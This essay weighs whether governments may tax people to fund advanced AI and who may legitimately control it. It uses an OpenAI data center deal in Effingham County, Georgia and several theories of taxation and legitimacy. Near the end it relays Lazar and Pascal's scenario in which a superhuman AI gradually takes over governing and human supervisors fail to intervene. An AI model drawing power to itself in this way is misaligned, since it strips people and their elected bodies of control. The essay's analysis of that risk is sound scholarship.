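# Taxing the Public to Build Advanced AI, and Who May Control It

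## The two questions and the terms they need

Transformative AI, or advanced AI, is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the work towards it happens at a few frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments already help to pay for that work, and some people want them to pay much more because the benefits (new medicines, faster science, higher incomes) could reach everybody. A tax for this purpose is coercive taxation, which means the state enforces payment by law whether or not the payer agrees with the purpose. Some critics object to the payment, and others to the power it gives whoever builds and directs the technology. The two questions are therefore whether a state may make people pay for advanced AI, and who may control the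 result.

Effingham County, a mostly rural county of 75,000 people in the US state of Georgia, has faced both questions on a small scale. On July 21, 2026, its Industrial Development Authority, a public board that negotiates with incoming businesses, approved a $20 billion OpenAI data center, a campus of computers for AI. The local news site The Current pieced the deal together from public records in *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) and reported that OpenAI will pay half the ordinary property tax rate on its building and equipment for 15 years. The authority had announced the meeting in an email to seven people. Three OpenAI delegates attended, but no one from the general public did.

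A resident who thinks that advanced AI will do nobody any good may still pay towards it through forgone tax. Most of the residents whom reporters quoted had other complaints, chiefly the secrecy, the noise and the power bills. The authority's chief executive expects about $870 million in tax from OpenAI over the 15 years. If that is tax at the half rate, local public bodies forgo roughly as much again, unless OpenAI would otherwise have gone elsewhere, in which case they forgo nothing. Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) reports that the county expects the average homeowner's property tax to fall by 40%. OpenAI describes the project as entirely privately funded in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

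People outside the county more clearly pay for the deal. Georgia gives extra money to school districts with a small tax base relative to their number of students. The deal keeps the data center off the list of taxable property, so Effingham's schools keep that grant, and taxpayers elsewhere in Georgia, who have no vote in Effingham, continue to fund it.

OpenAI's management decides which models to train, who may use them and on what terms, and nobody in Georgia can vote that management out. OpenAI has invited residents to help shape how the project serves the county. This is democratic input, meaning public advice that a developer may ignore, rather than democratic control, meaning a public decision that binds the developer.

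### Why one answer does not settle the other

Suppose a state spends tax money on an AI system that designs antibiotics. The drugs work, nobody would have found them otherwise, and every hospital may copy the recipes. A health ministry runs the system, and an elected parliament can overrule the ministry or dismiss its head. In this case the tax looks justified, and the ministry's control of the system looks legitimate.

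Suppose the system produces the same drugs, but the founder of a private company now has the only say over which diseases it works on, and no law lets anyone overrule that choice. The tax still buys what it bought before. Whether the founder has the right to decide for everyone else is a separate question, and producing good drugs does not establish that right.

Suppose instead that the ministry stays, but private laboratories were about to find the same drugs with their own money. Nobody needs to doubt the ministry's authority, but the tax bought nothing. If the unaccountable founder receives the money for drugs that were coming anyway, the answer to both questions is no.

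Philosophers make a similar distinction when they judge whole states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reports Philip Pettit's view that a state can impose a just order illegitimately and an unjust order legitimately. John Rawls accepts only the second possibility, because he holds that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. Rawls would therefore not call the founder's arrangement fully just. A tax can still be worth paying under an arrangement that is not fully just, so the two questions remain separate on either view.

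The two questions affect each other. A founder who can withhold the drugs makes the benefit less certain, which weakens the case for the tax. But the objection to the founder does not depend on anyone paying money. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center* reports that a resident named Carrie Weber rejected a tax cut at a public meeting on the data center. After officials had spent over an hour on the project's merits, she told the commissioners that people there "would rather pay taxes than sell our souls".

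### Public goods and free riding

In economics, a public good is something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. National defense is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts it with a film in a cinema, which economists call a club good because one person can watch without taking anything from other viewers, but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket.

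Most of what AI companies sell is not a public good. A model behind a subscription is closer to the cinema, because the company can exclude people who don't pay. Computing time is an ordinary private good, because a chip that is working for one customer can't work for another at the same time. A scientific discovery that the model helps to make becomes a public good once somebody publishes it, unless a patent restricts its use. A company can also change which category its model belongs to, since letting anyone download it gives up most of the power to exclude. "AI is a public good" is therefore too broad a claim to justify a tax. The justification depends on which AI product the money buys and on what terms people get it.

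Public goods invite free riding, which is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's eighteenth-century example of how this gets worse in larger groups. Two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, but among a thousand people, each looks for an excuse to leave the cost to the rest.

A small example in *Public Goods* gives the arithmetic. Bob and Sally would each gain 100 from a radio station that costs 150.

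- If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead.
- If one pays alone, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100.
- If neither pays, there is no station and both get zero.

Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does, and the same goes for Sally. So neither pays, though both would have preferred to split the cost. A tax of 75 on each gets the station built and leaves both better off. This is the textbook case for making people pay. Real people are less selfish than Bob and Sally. In experiments with games of this kind, contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the ideal total, then decline as the game repeats.

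Unlike a free rider, the doubter in Effingham does not want the good, so this explanation does not apply to them. If the station is worth only 60 to Bob, the total value of 160 still exceeds the cost, but a tax of 75 leaves him 15 worse off while Sally gains 25. Sally could compensate Bob, but the tax does not require her to. If the station is worth nothing to Bob, the total value is 100, which is less than the cost, so it should not be built. With advanced AI, people disagree about what these values are, and a government that taxes for it has to choose whose estimate to use.

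### Legitimacy, accountability and domination

Legitimacy is the right to hold and use power over others. The sociologist Max Weber used the word to mean people's belief that their rulers have this right, and a poll could measure that belief. Popularity is evidence of the belief but does not settle whether it is correct. A company with a billion contented users may still have no right to make decisions for them, or for people who never signed up.

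Legality is a separate matter. Georgia law lets public agencies negotiate with businesses in confidence, and the development authority's chief executive says that its meetings comply with state law. The Current points out that the notice went out three business days ahead, while the statute calls for seven days before a regular meeting. Even if a court found every notice in order, Larry Holloway, a retired mill worker who has lived in the county for 50 years, would still have a complaint. "That's not how democracy is supposed to work," Holloway said in The Current's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026), and his objection also applies to a law that permits such a vote.

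Competence is the hardest of these to keep separate, because frontier AI companies know more about AI than the people they affect. But skill alone gives no right to rule, just as it does not entitle a surgeon to operate on someone who has refused. The philosopher Joseph Raz comes closest to linking competence with the right to rule. He argues that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Even on this account, the reasons that count are those of the people under the authority, so a company's skill at pursuing its own aims does not justify its authority over them.

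Accountability means having to answer to someone who can inspect, overrule, punish or remove the power holder. Different bodies often hold these powers. Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the electricity company, may review that company's contract with OpenAI but may not veto it. OpenAI has promised a yearly public audit by an independent firm, which provides only inspection. The elected county commissioners nominate the development authority's members, as Commissioner Roger Burdette conceded in The Current's *2 Effingham voters quiz their commissioner* (2026), but they had no vote when the authority made the deal. They do vote on the site plan, and they postponed that vote to November 17 after Burdette asked for clearer assurances about noise, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026). Residents have also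 sued over the county's handling of the project, as Krugman (2026) reports in *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*.

Removal worked unevenly. In November 2026, voters voted out the local state legislator amid anger over the data center (Coker, 2026, *David Dillie wins House District 161 election amid anger over data center*), but they re-elected Burdette (Effingham Herald, 2026, *Effingham County Rejects SPLOST, Approves Property Tax Relief*). The board that approved the deal was not on the ballot.

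Domination is being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. The standard example is the slave of a kind master, who is never whipped but has no protection against it. A company that gave everyone an excellent free AI doctor, but could cut off any patient without giving a reason, would dominate everyone who relied on it, even if it harmed nobody. Burdette told residents in July, "You should trust us," but people have less need to trust whoever makes a decision when they can overrule it.

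### How public money reaches a technology

Governments pay for technology in several ways, and each leaves the public with a different hold on the result.

| Form | What the state does | What the public holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Gives money for a stated piece of work and asks for no repayment | Any conditions that the state attached |
| Procurement | Buys a product or service, such as software for a ministry | The product, and the option of buying elsewhere next time |
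| Tax relief | Collects less from a company than the ordinary rate | Usually a promise of jobs or investment |
| Loan or guarantee | Lends money, or promises to repay a lender if the company cannot | A claim to repayment, or the bill if the company fails |
| Share purchase | Buys part of the company | A share of any profits, and votes if the shares carry them |
| State-run project | Employs the researchers and owns the machines | The technology itself |

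Tax relief is the easiest to overlook, because no money leaves the treasury. One Georgia sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $474.2 million in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) by DOAA, the state's audit department. Share purchases have become more common in the United States. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) lists significant government holdings in companies including the chipmaker Intel and US Steel.

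A state can also acquire shares without buying them, through an equity tax, which a company pays in its own shares instead of cash. The shares might go into a public wealth fund (also called a sovereign wealth fund), a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the state. In public AI, public bodies fund, provide and govern the AI models or computing capacity themselves, which goes further than owning part of a company. Even public AI does not guarantee democratic control, since a government can run a laboratory in secret.

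### Capability and safety

Capability spending makes AI systems able to do more. It pays for chips, data centers, electricity and the training of larger models. Safety spending is meant to keep the systems from causing harm. It pays for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities, researching how to make them do what their designers intend, and guarding them against theft.

The free-rider argument is much stronger for safety. A company can charge customers for a more capable model, so private investors have a reason to pay for one, and a government that adds money may only replace theirs. A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can read the published results and people who never buy its products share in the protection. The doubter's position changes too. Someone who expects no benefit from AI has little reason to help build it, but may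 have a good reason to pay for protection from it. (Someone who thinks that AI will never amount to much has no reason to pay for either.)

The cost-benefit calculation also differs between safety and capability spending. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, including risks to life. To price those risks, analysts use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government assigns to preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. If a safety program cut the risk of death by one in a million for each of 300 million people, it would prevent 300 expected deaths, and an analyst would count that as a $3 billion benefit. For capability spending, the main benefit is the output that companies would not have produced without the money, which is hard to estimate.

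The two are hard to separate. The same computers can train a model or test it. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell and more obedient to its owner. Obedience matters for the question of control because a perfectly obedient system adds to the power of whoever gives it orders.

### Who disputes the matter

The disagreement does not follow party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the American left, introduced a bill in June 2026 to give the public shares in AI companies, and President Donald Trump spoke warmly of a similar idea the same month. Zuckerman, a columnist for the British magazine *Prospect*, suspects that a public fund would shield the companies from regulation and competition. After a boardroom fight at OpenAI, the consultant Alex Leader argued in *Charting a New Course* (2023) that democratic governments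 should lead AI development themselves. In Georgia, the Republican governor has courted data centers, while Democratic Senator Raphael Warnock wants to halt their construction until safeguards are in place, according to his office's release *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. The crowd that confronted OpenAI in Effingham included lifelong Republicans and left-wing high school students.

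## Philosophical arguments about taxing people for an expected benefit

Bob and Sally could count on getting their radio station once they paid for it, but people taxed to build advanced AI might never get it. An argument for such a tax therefore has to account for the probability that the AI will be built.

### A hundred people and a 10% chance

Suppose 100 people can fund a project by paying 1 each. The project has a 10% chance of giving each person 20, including anyone who did not pay, and otherwise gives nothing. The argument for a tax has five steps.

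1. A 10% chance of 20 is worth 2 in expectation. If everyone pays 1, everyone is 1 ahead on average.
2. Each payment buys a hundredth of that chance (assuming that success becomes likelier in proportion to the money). It is worth 2 to the group, but only 0.02 to the person who makes it.
3. Each person therefore does better by keeping the 1, whatever the others do, and the project gets no money.
4. A tax of 1 each funds the project and leaves everyone better off in expectation.
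5. A state may make people pay for something if all of them expect to gain from it and they can't get it any other way.

Only step 5 is a moral claim, and it is a modest one. The philosopher David Schmidtz, quoted in *Public goods and government action* (Anomaly, 2015), counts this modesty among the most attractive features of the public-goods argument. But the claim is modest only as long as everyone actually expects to gain.

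Expected value is a decent guide to whether a tax is worthwhile if the tax is small, but not if it is ruinous. Nine times in ten the project fails and everyone loses 1, which is easy to bear if the tax is small. Someone who owns 100 and has to pay 50 for a 10% chance of 1,000 faces the same ratio of gain to cost, but will probably end up with half of what they had. The hundred people can't insure one another either, because they all win or all lose together.

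Now suppose that some of the payers put the chance at 1%. They expect to get back 0.2 for the 1 they pay, a net loss of 0.8. Anyone who puts the chance above 5% should want the project. A government might add up everyone's expected benefits and compare the total with the cost. With 55 doubters and 45 believers, the total is 101, which just exceeds the cost of 100, even though a majority would vote no.

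I̶t is tempting to stop there, but adding up the estimates is a mistake.

Bob can value a radio station at 60 while Sally values it at 100, and both can be right because their tastes differ. But a project's chance of success doesn't depend on taste. If the doubters are right about that chance, the project is worth 20 to the whole group, including the believers, and 100 is far too much to pay for it.

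The argument can also fail if investors would have funded the project without the tax. If they would have funded all of it, everyone has the same 10% chance either way, and each taxpayer simply loses 1. If their funding would have produced an 8% chance, the tax buys the other 2 percentage points, worth 0.4 to each person who pays 1. For AI capability, this is the most damaging change of premise, since investors plainly are paying. The price of the result matters too. If a company charges 15 for something worth 20, each customer gains 5, or 0.5 in expectation, so taxpayers who funded it lose half their money on average unless they get something else in return.

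Finally, some people may lose if the project succeeds. Anomaly gives the example of a public park, which is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies. Suppose that success would put 10 of the 100 out of work and leave each of them 20 worse off. Each would then have an expected loss of 2, plus the 1 paid in tax. The project still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead. But it fails the stricter Pareto test, which requires that nobody end up worse off. Paying each loser 3 would allow it to pass, at a cost of 30 out of the winners' combined expected gain of 90. Without the payment, the tax benefits some people at the expense of others, and step 5 no longer applies.

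Some economists reply that people should judge policies together, because under good constitutional rules a person loses on some, gains on others and can expect to come out ahead overall. This is a fair defense of ordinary budgets, which consist of many small bets. It is weaker for advanced AI, because if the technology is as important as its supporters think, gains from other policies, such as a new bridge or a better flu vaccine, will not make up for losing on it.

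### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to pay that does not rest on self-interest. He argued in 1955 that when people accept limits on their freedom in order to run a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls later added that people have this duty only if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

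Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a benefit people didn't ask for creates no debt, even if they are glad to have it. He imagines that your neighbors find a public address system and assign each adult one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick asks whether you owe them a day and answers "surely not", because you might rather have had no broadcasts and kept your day. He makes the same point with the example of someone who throws books into people's houses and then demands payment.

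Defenders of fair play answer with the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence would benefit everyone much more than the work would burden them, and no one can build it to protect only the people who agreed to it. A villager who refuses to carry wood for the fence does seem to act unfairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* sets out three conditions that George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, uses to distinguish cases where people owe a contribution from cases where they don't. The good must be worth the effort, the benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed, and the good must be "presumptively beneficial", meaning that people can hardly live a satisfactory life without it. Defense meets this last condition, but entertainment does not.

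A chatbot subscription doesn't qualify either, and doesn't need to, since the company can charge the people who want it. A cure for a common cancer might qualify once it exists. But a tax for advanced AI comes before the benefit, and Hart's principle applies to people who have already benefited from what others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that if no one has started contributing to a good, no one is free riding, so it is hard to see who is treating whom unfairly.

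One could answer that a chance of benefiting is itself a benefit. An army protects even people who are never attacked, and Klosko (2014), in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, argues that a man who receives national defense owes his share even if he turns out not to have needed it. But that army already exists. Someone who pays for research towards a machine that nobody has built gets something closer to a lottery ticket that they did not choose to buy.

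AI safety research is much more like the fence that protects a village from tigers, except that some of the people it would protect are creating the danger by developing advanced AI. It seems odd to ask everyone to pay an equal share of the cost.

Even a successful fair-play argument shows only that refusing to pay is wrong. The villagers could build the fence anyway and think badly of the man who didn't help. To justify forcing him, they also need to show that the fence matters enough and that they could not reasonably expect to build it without force. A. John Simmons, a longstanding critic of fair-play arguments, doubts that modern taxpayers resemble the villagers, because he thinks most of them see public services as something they buy from a central authority rather than something their fellow citizens cooperate to provide.

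### Forced labor and the myth of ownership

Nozick's more general objection to taxes is that taxing earnings from labor "is on a par with forced labor", because taking the earnings of five hours' work is like making the person work five hours for someone else's purpose. One reply is that taxpayers can choose their work, or earn less and pay less. Nozick answers that people forced to work are still forced laborers even if they can choose between two jobs, or among many.

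Nozick also compares two people, one who is happy looking at sunsets and another who likes movies and works extra hours to buy tickets. He asks why the state may seize the second person's wages to help the needy if it may not seize the first person's leisure. In a footnote, he says he is unsure whether such taxation is a kind of forced labor or only closely resembles it.

Scholars disagree about how much taxation Nozick's objection allows. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* reads him as allowing taxes for a minimal state, which protects people and does little else, but not for welfare, the arts or scientific research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* denies that his minimal state taxes anyone. Both readings rule out a tax for building AI, but they also rule out a tax for cancer research, so the objection gives no special reason to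 oppose spending on AI. The objection is also specifically about taxes on wages. Nozick wanted to extend it to interest and profits but did not do so in that discussion, and Salsman reports in *The Independent Review* that Nozick later endorsed inheritance taxes.

Nozick's remarks on pollution are more useful here. If airplane noise makes life worse for people near an airport, he thinks it fairest for the airlines, and ultimately their passengers, to pay for soundproofing. By the same reasoning, AI developers and their customers, rather than the general public, should pay for protection against AI. This is a good objection to a general tax for AI safety, and people can accept it without accepting Nozick's other views.

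The best-known reply to the forced-labor argument is Murphy and Nagel's *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). Nozick assumes that people own their pre-tax income and that the state then takes some of it. Murphy and Nagel answer that property rights are created by law, and that the tax system is a central part of that law. People could not earn their current salaries without enforceable contracts, courts and police, and the courts and police could not exist without taxes. They conclude that pre-tax income has no moral standing of its own, and that people should judge the whole set of economic rules by its effects on liberty, welfare and equality.

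*On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* argues that Murphy and Nagel's conclusion does not follow merely from property being a human invention. A point in tennis exists only because of the rules, yet an umpire who takes one away on a whim still wrongs the player. The paper finds the conclusion plausible for a narrower reason: people do have a right to the fruits of their labor, but nobody can tell what those fruits are until laws and customs have fixed the terms of fair bargaining and pricing. *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights* takes a middle position, concluding that full moral ownership of something rules out taxing it, while several slightly weaker forms of ownership do not.

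The two views disagree about Effingham's tax break. On Nozick's view, a county that charges OpenAI half the usual rate is merely taking less from it. For Murphy and Nagel, the full rate and the half rate are both only rules, so the county must justify the tax break as it would justify writing OpenAI a check for the same amount.

Murphy and Nagel remove an objection to taxing people for AI, but they give no reason to do it. Bruenig (2013), in *How to argue for public goods*, quotes their observation that someone could favor generous cash transfers and almost no public provision, so that people decide how to spend their share. Someone who accepts their whole theory could therefore still want the AI money paid out in cash.

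### Safe AI as a global public good

A country that learns how to keep powerful AI safe also protects people who never paid its taxes. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, analyzes this problem using the economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods by whose effort they depend on. Asteroid defense depends on the single best effort, because one capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody and has enough reason to do so for its own sake. The non-use of nuclear weapons depends on mutual restraint among all the countries that have them.

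Wulfsohn places the technical work of controlling a superintelligent system with asteroid defense. Keeping any one country or faction from seizing the benefits belongs with nuclear restraint. (The analysis assumes that governments lead the development of AI, which Wulfsohn acknowledges was not the case in 2016.)

If this is right, taxes can pay for only part of what safe AI requires. One country's taxpayers may sensibly fund the technical work if they gain more than they pay, even though foreigners benefit for free. Restraint, by contrast, needs no financing in Barrett's scheme, but agreements to practice it are hard to enforce.

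The comparison with asteroids is probably too hopeful, though. One good effort may be enough to find a safety method, but the method works only where developers use it, while an asteroid is no longer a threat once it has been deflected. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, safety depends on the weakest effort, as Barrett says of guarding nuclear materials. Wulfsohn himself expects that countries racing each other may put speed ahead of safety. In that case, a tax could pay for excellent research without protecting anyone.

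### Counting the people who might live later

The worked example counted only living people, and the sums change enormously if future people count as well. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that very advanced technology could sustain a huge population of happy people across the reachable universe, and that every year of delay means some of those lives never happen.

Suppose that 10 million billion future lives are at stake, and that a government program raises the chance of their existing by one in a billion. The expected gain is 10 million lives. At the usual value of $10 million a life, the program is worth $100 trillion, and almost any tax to fund it would be justified.

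Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should maximize safety, meaning the probability that the great future happens at all. Somebody who cites "astronomical waste" as a reason to build AI faster has missed this conclusion. By a rough calculation, if that future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth about 10 million years of delay. The argument therefore favors safety spending and counts against capability spending that adds even slightly to the risk. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that many later writers use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from a failed future rather than the loss from delay.

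Even the safety version faces serious objections. If a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh any ordinary good, a treasury could never fund a hospital while someone claimed such a chance of a larger benefit in the distant future. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The natural fix is to ignore very small chances, but that requires a cutoff, and a large program can fall below any cutoff once someone divides it into small enough parts.

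No one knows that the chance is one in a billion, either. If it is one in a trillion, the program is worth $100 billion, a thousand times less. If the spending instead makes catastrophe more likely by one in a billion, the program is worth minus $100 trillion. No one could distinguish these cases using the available evidence, so the calculation does not establish whether the program is good or bad.

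The payers may also die before the gains arrive. If each of the 100 people has a 40% chance of living to see the project succeed, their expected gain falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than the tax. The tax then becomes a gift to later generations. Such gifts can be fair. Anomaly thinks it may be worth paying now to eradicate polio, even if most of the beneficiaries are not yet born. But a gift must be justified differently from a bargain, and the larger it is, the more it matters whether the givers agreed to it. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who take future generations seriously, still think democracies should limit such spending to what ordinary cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own generosity support.

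### People who do not want it

Some people expect AI to fail, some expect it to take their jobs, and some, like Carrie Weber in Effingham, would refuse it even if they profited from it. How much their refusal should count depends partly on whether it is based on a mistake. Anomaly proposes that governments consider what people would want if they were reasonably well informed. In the early 2000s, many parents wanted an end to vaccine requirements because of a study, since retracted, that linked a childhood vaccine to autism. Anomaly thinks a government should not meet demands based on mistaken beliefs like this one.

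This helps less with AI, because no existing study settles what a future technology will do, and informed people disagree about it. In any case, Weber was not making a factual error. Anomaly also warns that officials could use the proposal to defend repressive laws by appealing to what citizens would want if they were wiser.

States already make people pay for things they reject. Pacifists pay taxes that fund armies, and the usual justification is that everybody needs protection and an army cannot defend a country without also defending those who object. The same argument can be made for taxing people to fund AI safety. It can be made for funding AI capability only where the threat is another country's AI, and then supporters of the tax have to show that the threat is real.

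Taxpayers fund research on Jupiter's chemistry even if they have no interest in Jupiter. The case for funding basic science is that nobody can patent a fact about the universe, so companies invest too little in discovering such facts. But a company can keep an AI model secret and charge people to use it. The comparison with science therefore supports public funding for discoveries that everyone may use, but not for the model itself.

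Publicly funded art may be the closest parallel to publicly funded AI, because it isn't indispensable and many people dislike it. A majority votes for it, the bill is small, and those who hate opera can stay at home. People who fear what AI will do to work or family life couldn't avoid its effects, because it would change the society around them, so they would lose more than their share of the bill.

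The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if a benefit is widespread enough and only compulsion can secure it, it could be unreasonable for people to object just because they don't gain from it. That seems right for someone who is bored by AI, but it doesn't address someone whom AI would harm. Where people disagree strongly about which goods are worth having, the encyclopedia proposes deciding democratically, which leaves open what limits should protect a minority from the majority's spending.

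### Pledges instead of taxes

A voluntary scheme would avoid most of these objections. The main candidate is the assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough other people pledge too. Some people who hold back would gladly contribute, unlike free riders, but fear wasting their money on a project that never raises enough. Anomaly calls this the assurance problem. An assurance contract removes that fear because nobody pays unless the project goes ahead.

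Suppose the 100 people sign a contract under which each pays 1, but only if all 100 sign. Any refusal stops the project, so nobody can benefit without paying, and everyone who believes in the 10% chance has reason to sign. But a single sincere doubter can also stop it. The organizers could instead ask for 80 signatures at 1.25 each. Each signer would still have an expected gain of 0.75, and up to 20 doubters would pay nothing. But a believer who expects 80 others to sign would rather be one of the 20 who don't pay, and no one can tell that believer apart from a sincere doubter.

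Fifty families who want a playground can probably solve this problem, but 300 million people can't. Finding the signers, bargaining with them and enforcing their pledges costs too much, and people in so large a group have more reason to hold out. Anomaly expects such contracts to fail for most global goods, and also for goods that span generations, since people who are not yet born can't sign.

Libertarians reasonably answer that people may supply some of a public good without taxes, even if they supply too little. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* argues that how much they would supply is an empirical question, and that the amount might be enough. Baltzly (2024) warns that people who confuse public goods with ordinary spillovers overlook solutions that the parties could negotiate themselves. Both points apply well to AI capability, where customers and investors already pay. They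 apply less well to safety, because incomplete protection does not keep the danger out.

Another option, between a pledge and an ordinary tax, is to collect the money only if the project succeeds. Investors put up the 100, and if the project works, the state takes 10 from each person's gain of 20 and repays the investors 1,000. People who put the chance of success at 10% expect to pay 1, as before. People who put it at 1% expect to pay 0.1 and gain 0.2, so they too expect to gain more than they pay. Anyone who dies before the project succeeds never pays. The scheme needs investors who put the chance at 10% or more. It is still a tax, and it doesn't help people who think success would be a disaster.

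## Philosophical arguments about who may control the technology

A tax that is due only if advanced AI succeeds would save doubters from paying for a failure, but it would give them no say over what a successful AI does. Someone, perhaps a frontier AI company or a government project, would still decide which requests the system refuses, which governments may use it, and what to train next. Philosophers have tried to base the right to make such decisions on the consent of the people affected, good results, fair democratic procedure, and reasons that people subject to the power can accept.

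### Four accounts of legitimacy

John Locke held in the seventeenth century that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, though he allowed the consent to be tacit. A company meets this test surprisingly well with its own customers, who at least accepted its terms of service. Few people ever agreed to join their state, and David Hume objected to Locke that almost all actual states began in violence. But a company's power also reaches people who never accepted its terms, such as a translator whose clients have switched to AI, or a borrower whose bank uses AI to screen applications. A government project has the same difficulty with foreigners, who can't even consent tacitly by staying in the country.

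Jeremy Bentham judged laws by how much they add to citizens' happiness. By that standard, a company or ministry that cures cancer has a good claim to its power. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron object, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this argument will convince only the people who gain. Christopher Wellman replies that a state may restrict a person's liberty because of what it does for others, not just for that person. But his reply depends on the state being the only way out of lawlessness. A company would have to show that the cure could come only if it had sole control of the technology, and it is hard to see why a cancer drug would need that.

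Plato thought the people who know best should rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) asks whether a superintelligent system could have a right to govern. Against Plato's view, it cites Daniel Viehoff's argument that one can trust experts completely and still deny that they may rule. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, adds that rule by the most competent would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together.

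Some philosophers ask whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate in an emergency, when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is solid and the democratic process is failing. A developer that says it must act before parliaments understand the danger is appealing to a similar justification. But for advanced AI, the evidence about what to do is not solid, since well-informed people disagree about whether to build it faster, slower or not at all.

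On the procedural account, a decision binds people because of how it was made. The philosopher David Estlund objects that fairness alone doesn't explain why the procedure should be democratic, since flipping a coin is also fair. Thomas Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. A company fails this test because its shareholders get votes in proportion to their shares, and most people own none. A government project passes if an elected parliament can direct it, but not if officials keep it secret from parliament. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that even an elected government can lose legitimacy through how it uses AI, for example if an agency automates decisions without giving people reasons or a proper appeal.

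Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. A company may have reasons almost everyone can accept for a particular rule, such as refusing to help with bioweapons because thousands could die, without having any for being the one that makes the rules. Owning the servers gives nobody else a reason to accept its decisions. A government that classifies its reasons also has trouble meeting this standard, because citizens can't assess reasons they aren't allowed to read.

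A democratic government could meet the procedural test and Rawls's test by opening its project to parliament and the public, but a company would have to give up its power to decide alone.

### A green light from the public

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask whether the public ever chose to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a computer system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median human. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. In their view, a few people at very few companies are choosing to pursue AGI, and they call this "self-evidently undemocratic".

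Most of the public debate is about guardrails, meaning rules to limit the harm from systems that companies will build anyway. Lazar and Pascal also want guardrails, but they want people to decide first whether to build AGI at all. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop a technology. They don't think a public-spirited company board can make that decision for the public, because no board can represent everyone whose life AGI would change.

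The cloning example shows that a democracy can ban a technology, but the argument also needs to show that inventors must wait for public approval. Nobody held a vote on the internet or the contraceptive pill. Elected governments could have banned AGI research, and some, such as Georgia's, have courted the industry instead. One could call that tacit approval, but it is weak evidence of consent because a government that leaves a technology alone may not have thought about it. The companies themselves also expect AGI to transform everyone's life, which makes the case for a prior vote stronger than it was for the pill.

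Lazar and Pascal argue that even if people vote yes, democratic input would not be enough, because whoever accepts the input also decides which questions are open. For example, they expect the public interest to conflict with profit when developers choose and filter training data. Once a company has taken tens of billions of dollars from investors, they think, that money will determine its priorities whatever its legal form. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* similarly criticizes OpenAI's grants for experiments in democratic input, because participants could only advise OpenAI, which kept the power to decide. Lazar and Pascal would have the public oversee private developers and also run a "public option", a capable developer that works only for the public interest. They think the National AI Research Resource, a US program that gives researchers computing power, could be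 a start but would need about ten times the commitment.

Their last argument applies even if AGI is safe and the public builds it. A system that is better than most people at every mental task will also be better at governing. People would have good reason to let it enforce rules, then choose which problems to work on, and eventually set their priorities. Democracy could end this way without anyone seizing power. They think human supervisors are unlikely to prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people fail to step in at the critical moment. If they are right, a law that lets parliament shut the system down will achieve little unless its members feel able to use it.

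### Who gets to decide

Lazar (2024) sets out the theory of power behind these arguments in *Automatic Authorities*. The paper defines power over people as the ability to change their prospects, options or beliefs, including by exposing them to risk. The amount of power depends on how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many of them it reaches. Someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a percent may therefore have a lot of power over an election, despite having little over any one voter.

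Lazar thinks that such power is objectionable even in good hands, because it threatens people's freedom, makes them unequal and takes away their control over their common life. Good results may outweigh these objections but do not answer them. Answering them requires that the right people hold the power and use it through fair procedures and for good ends.

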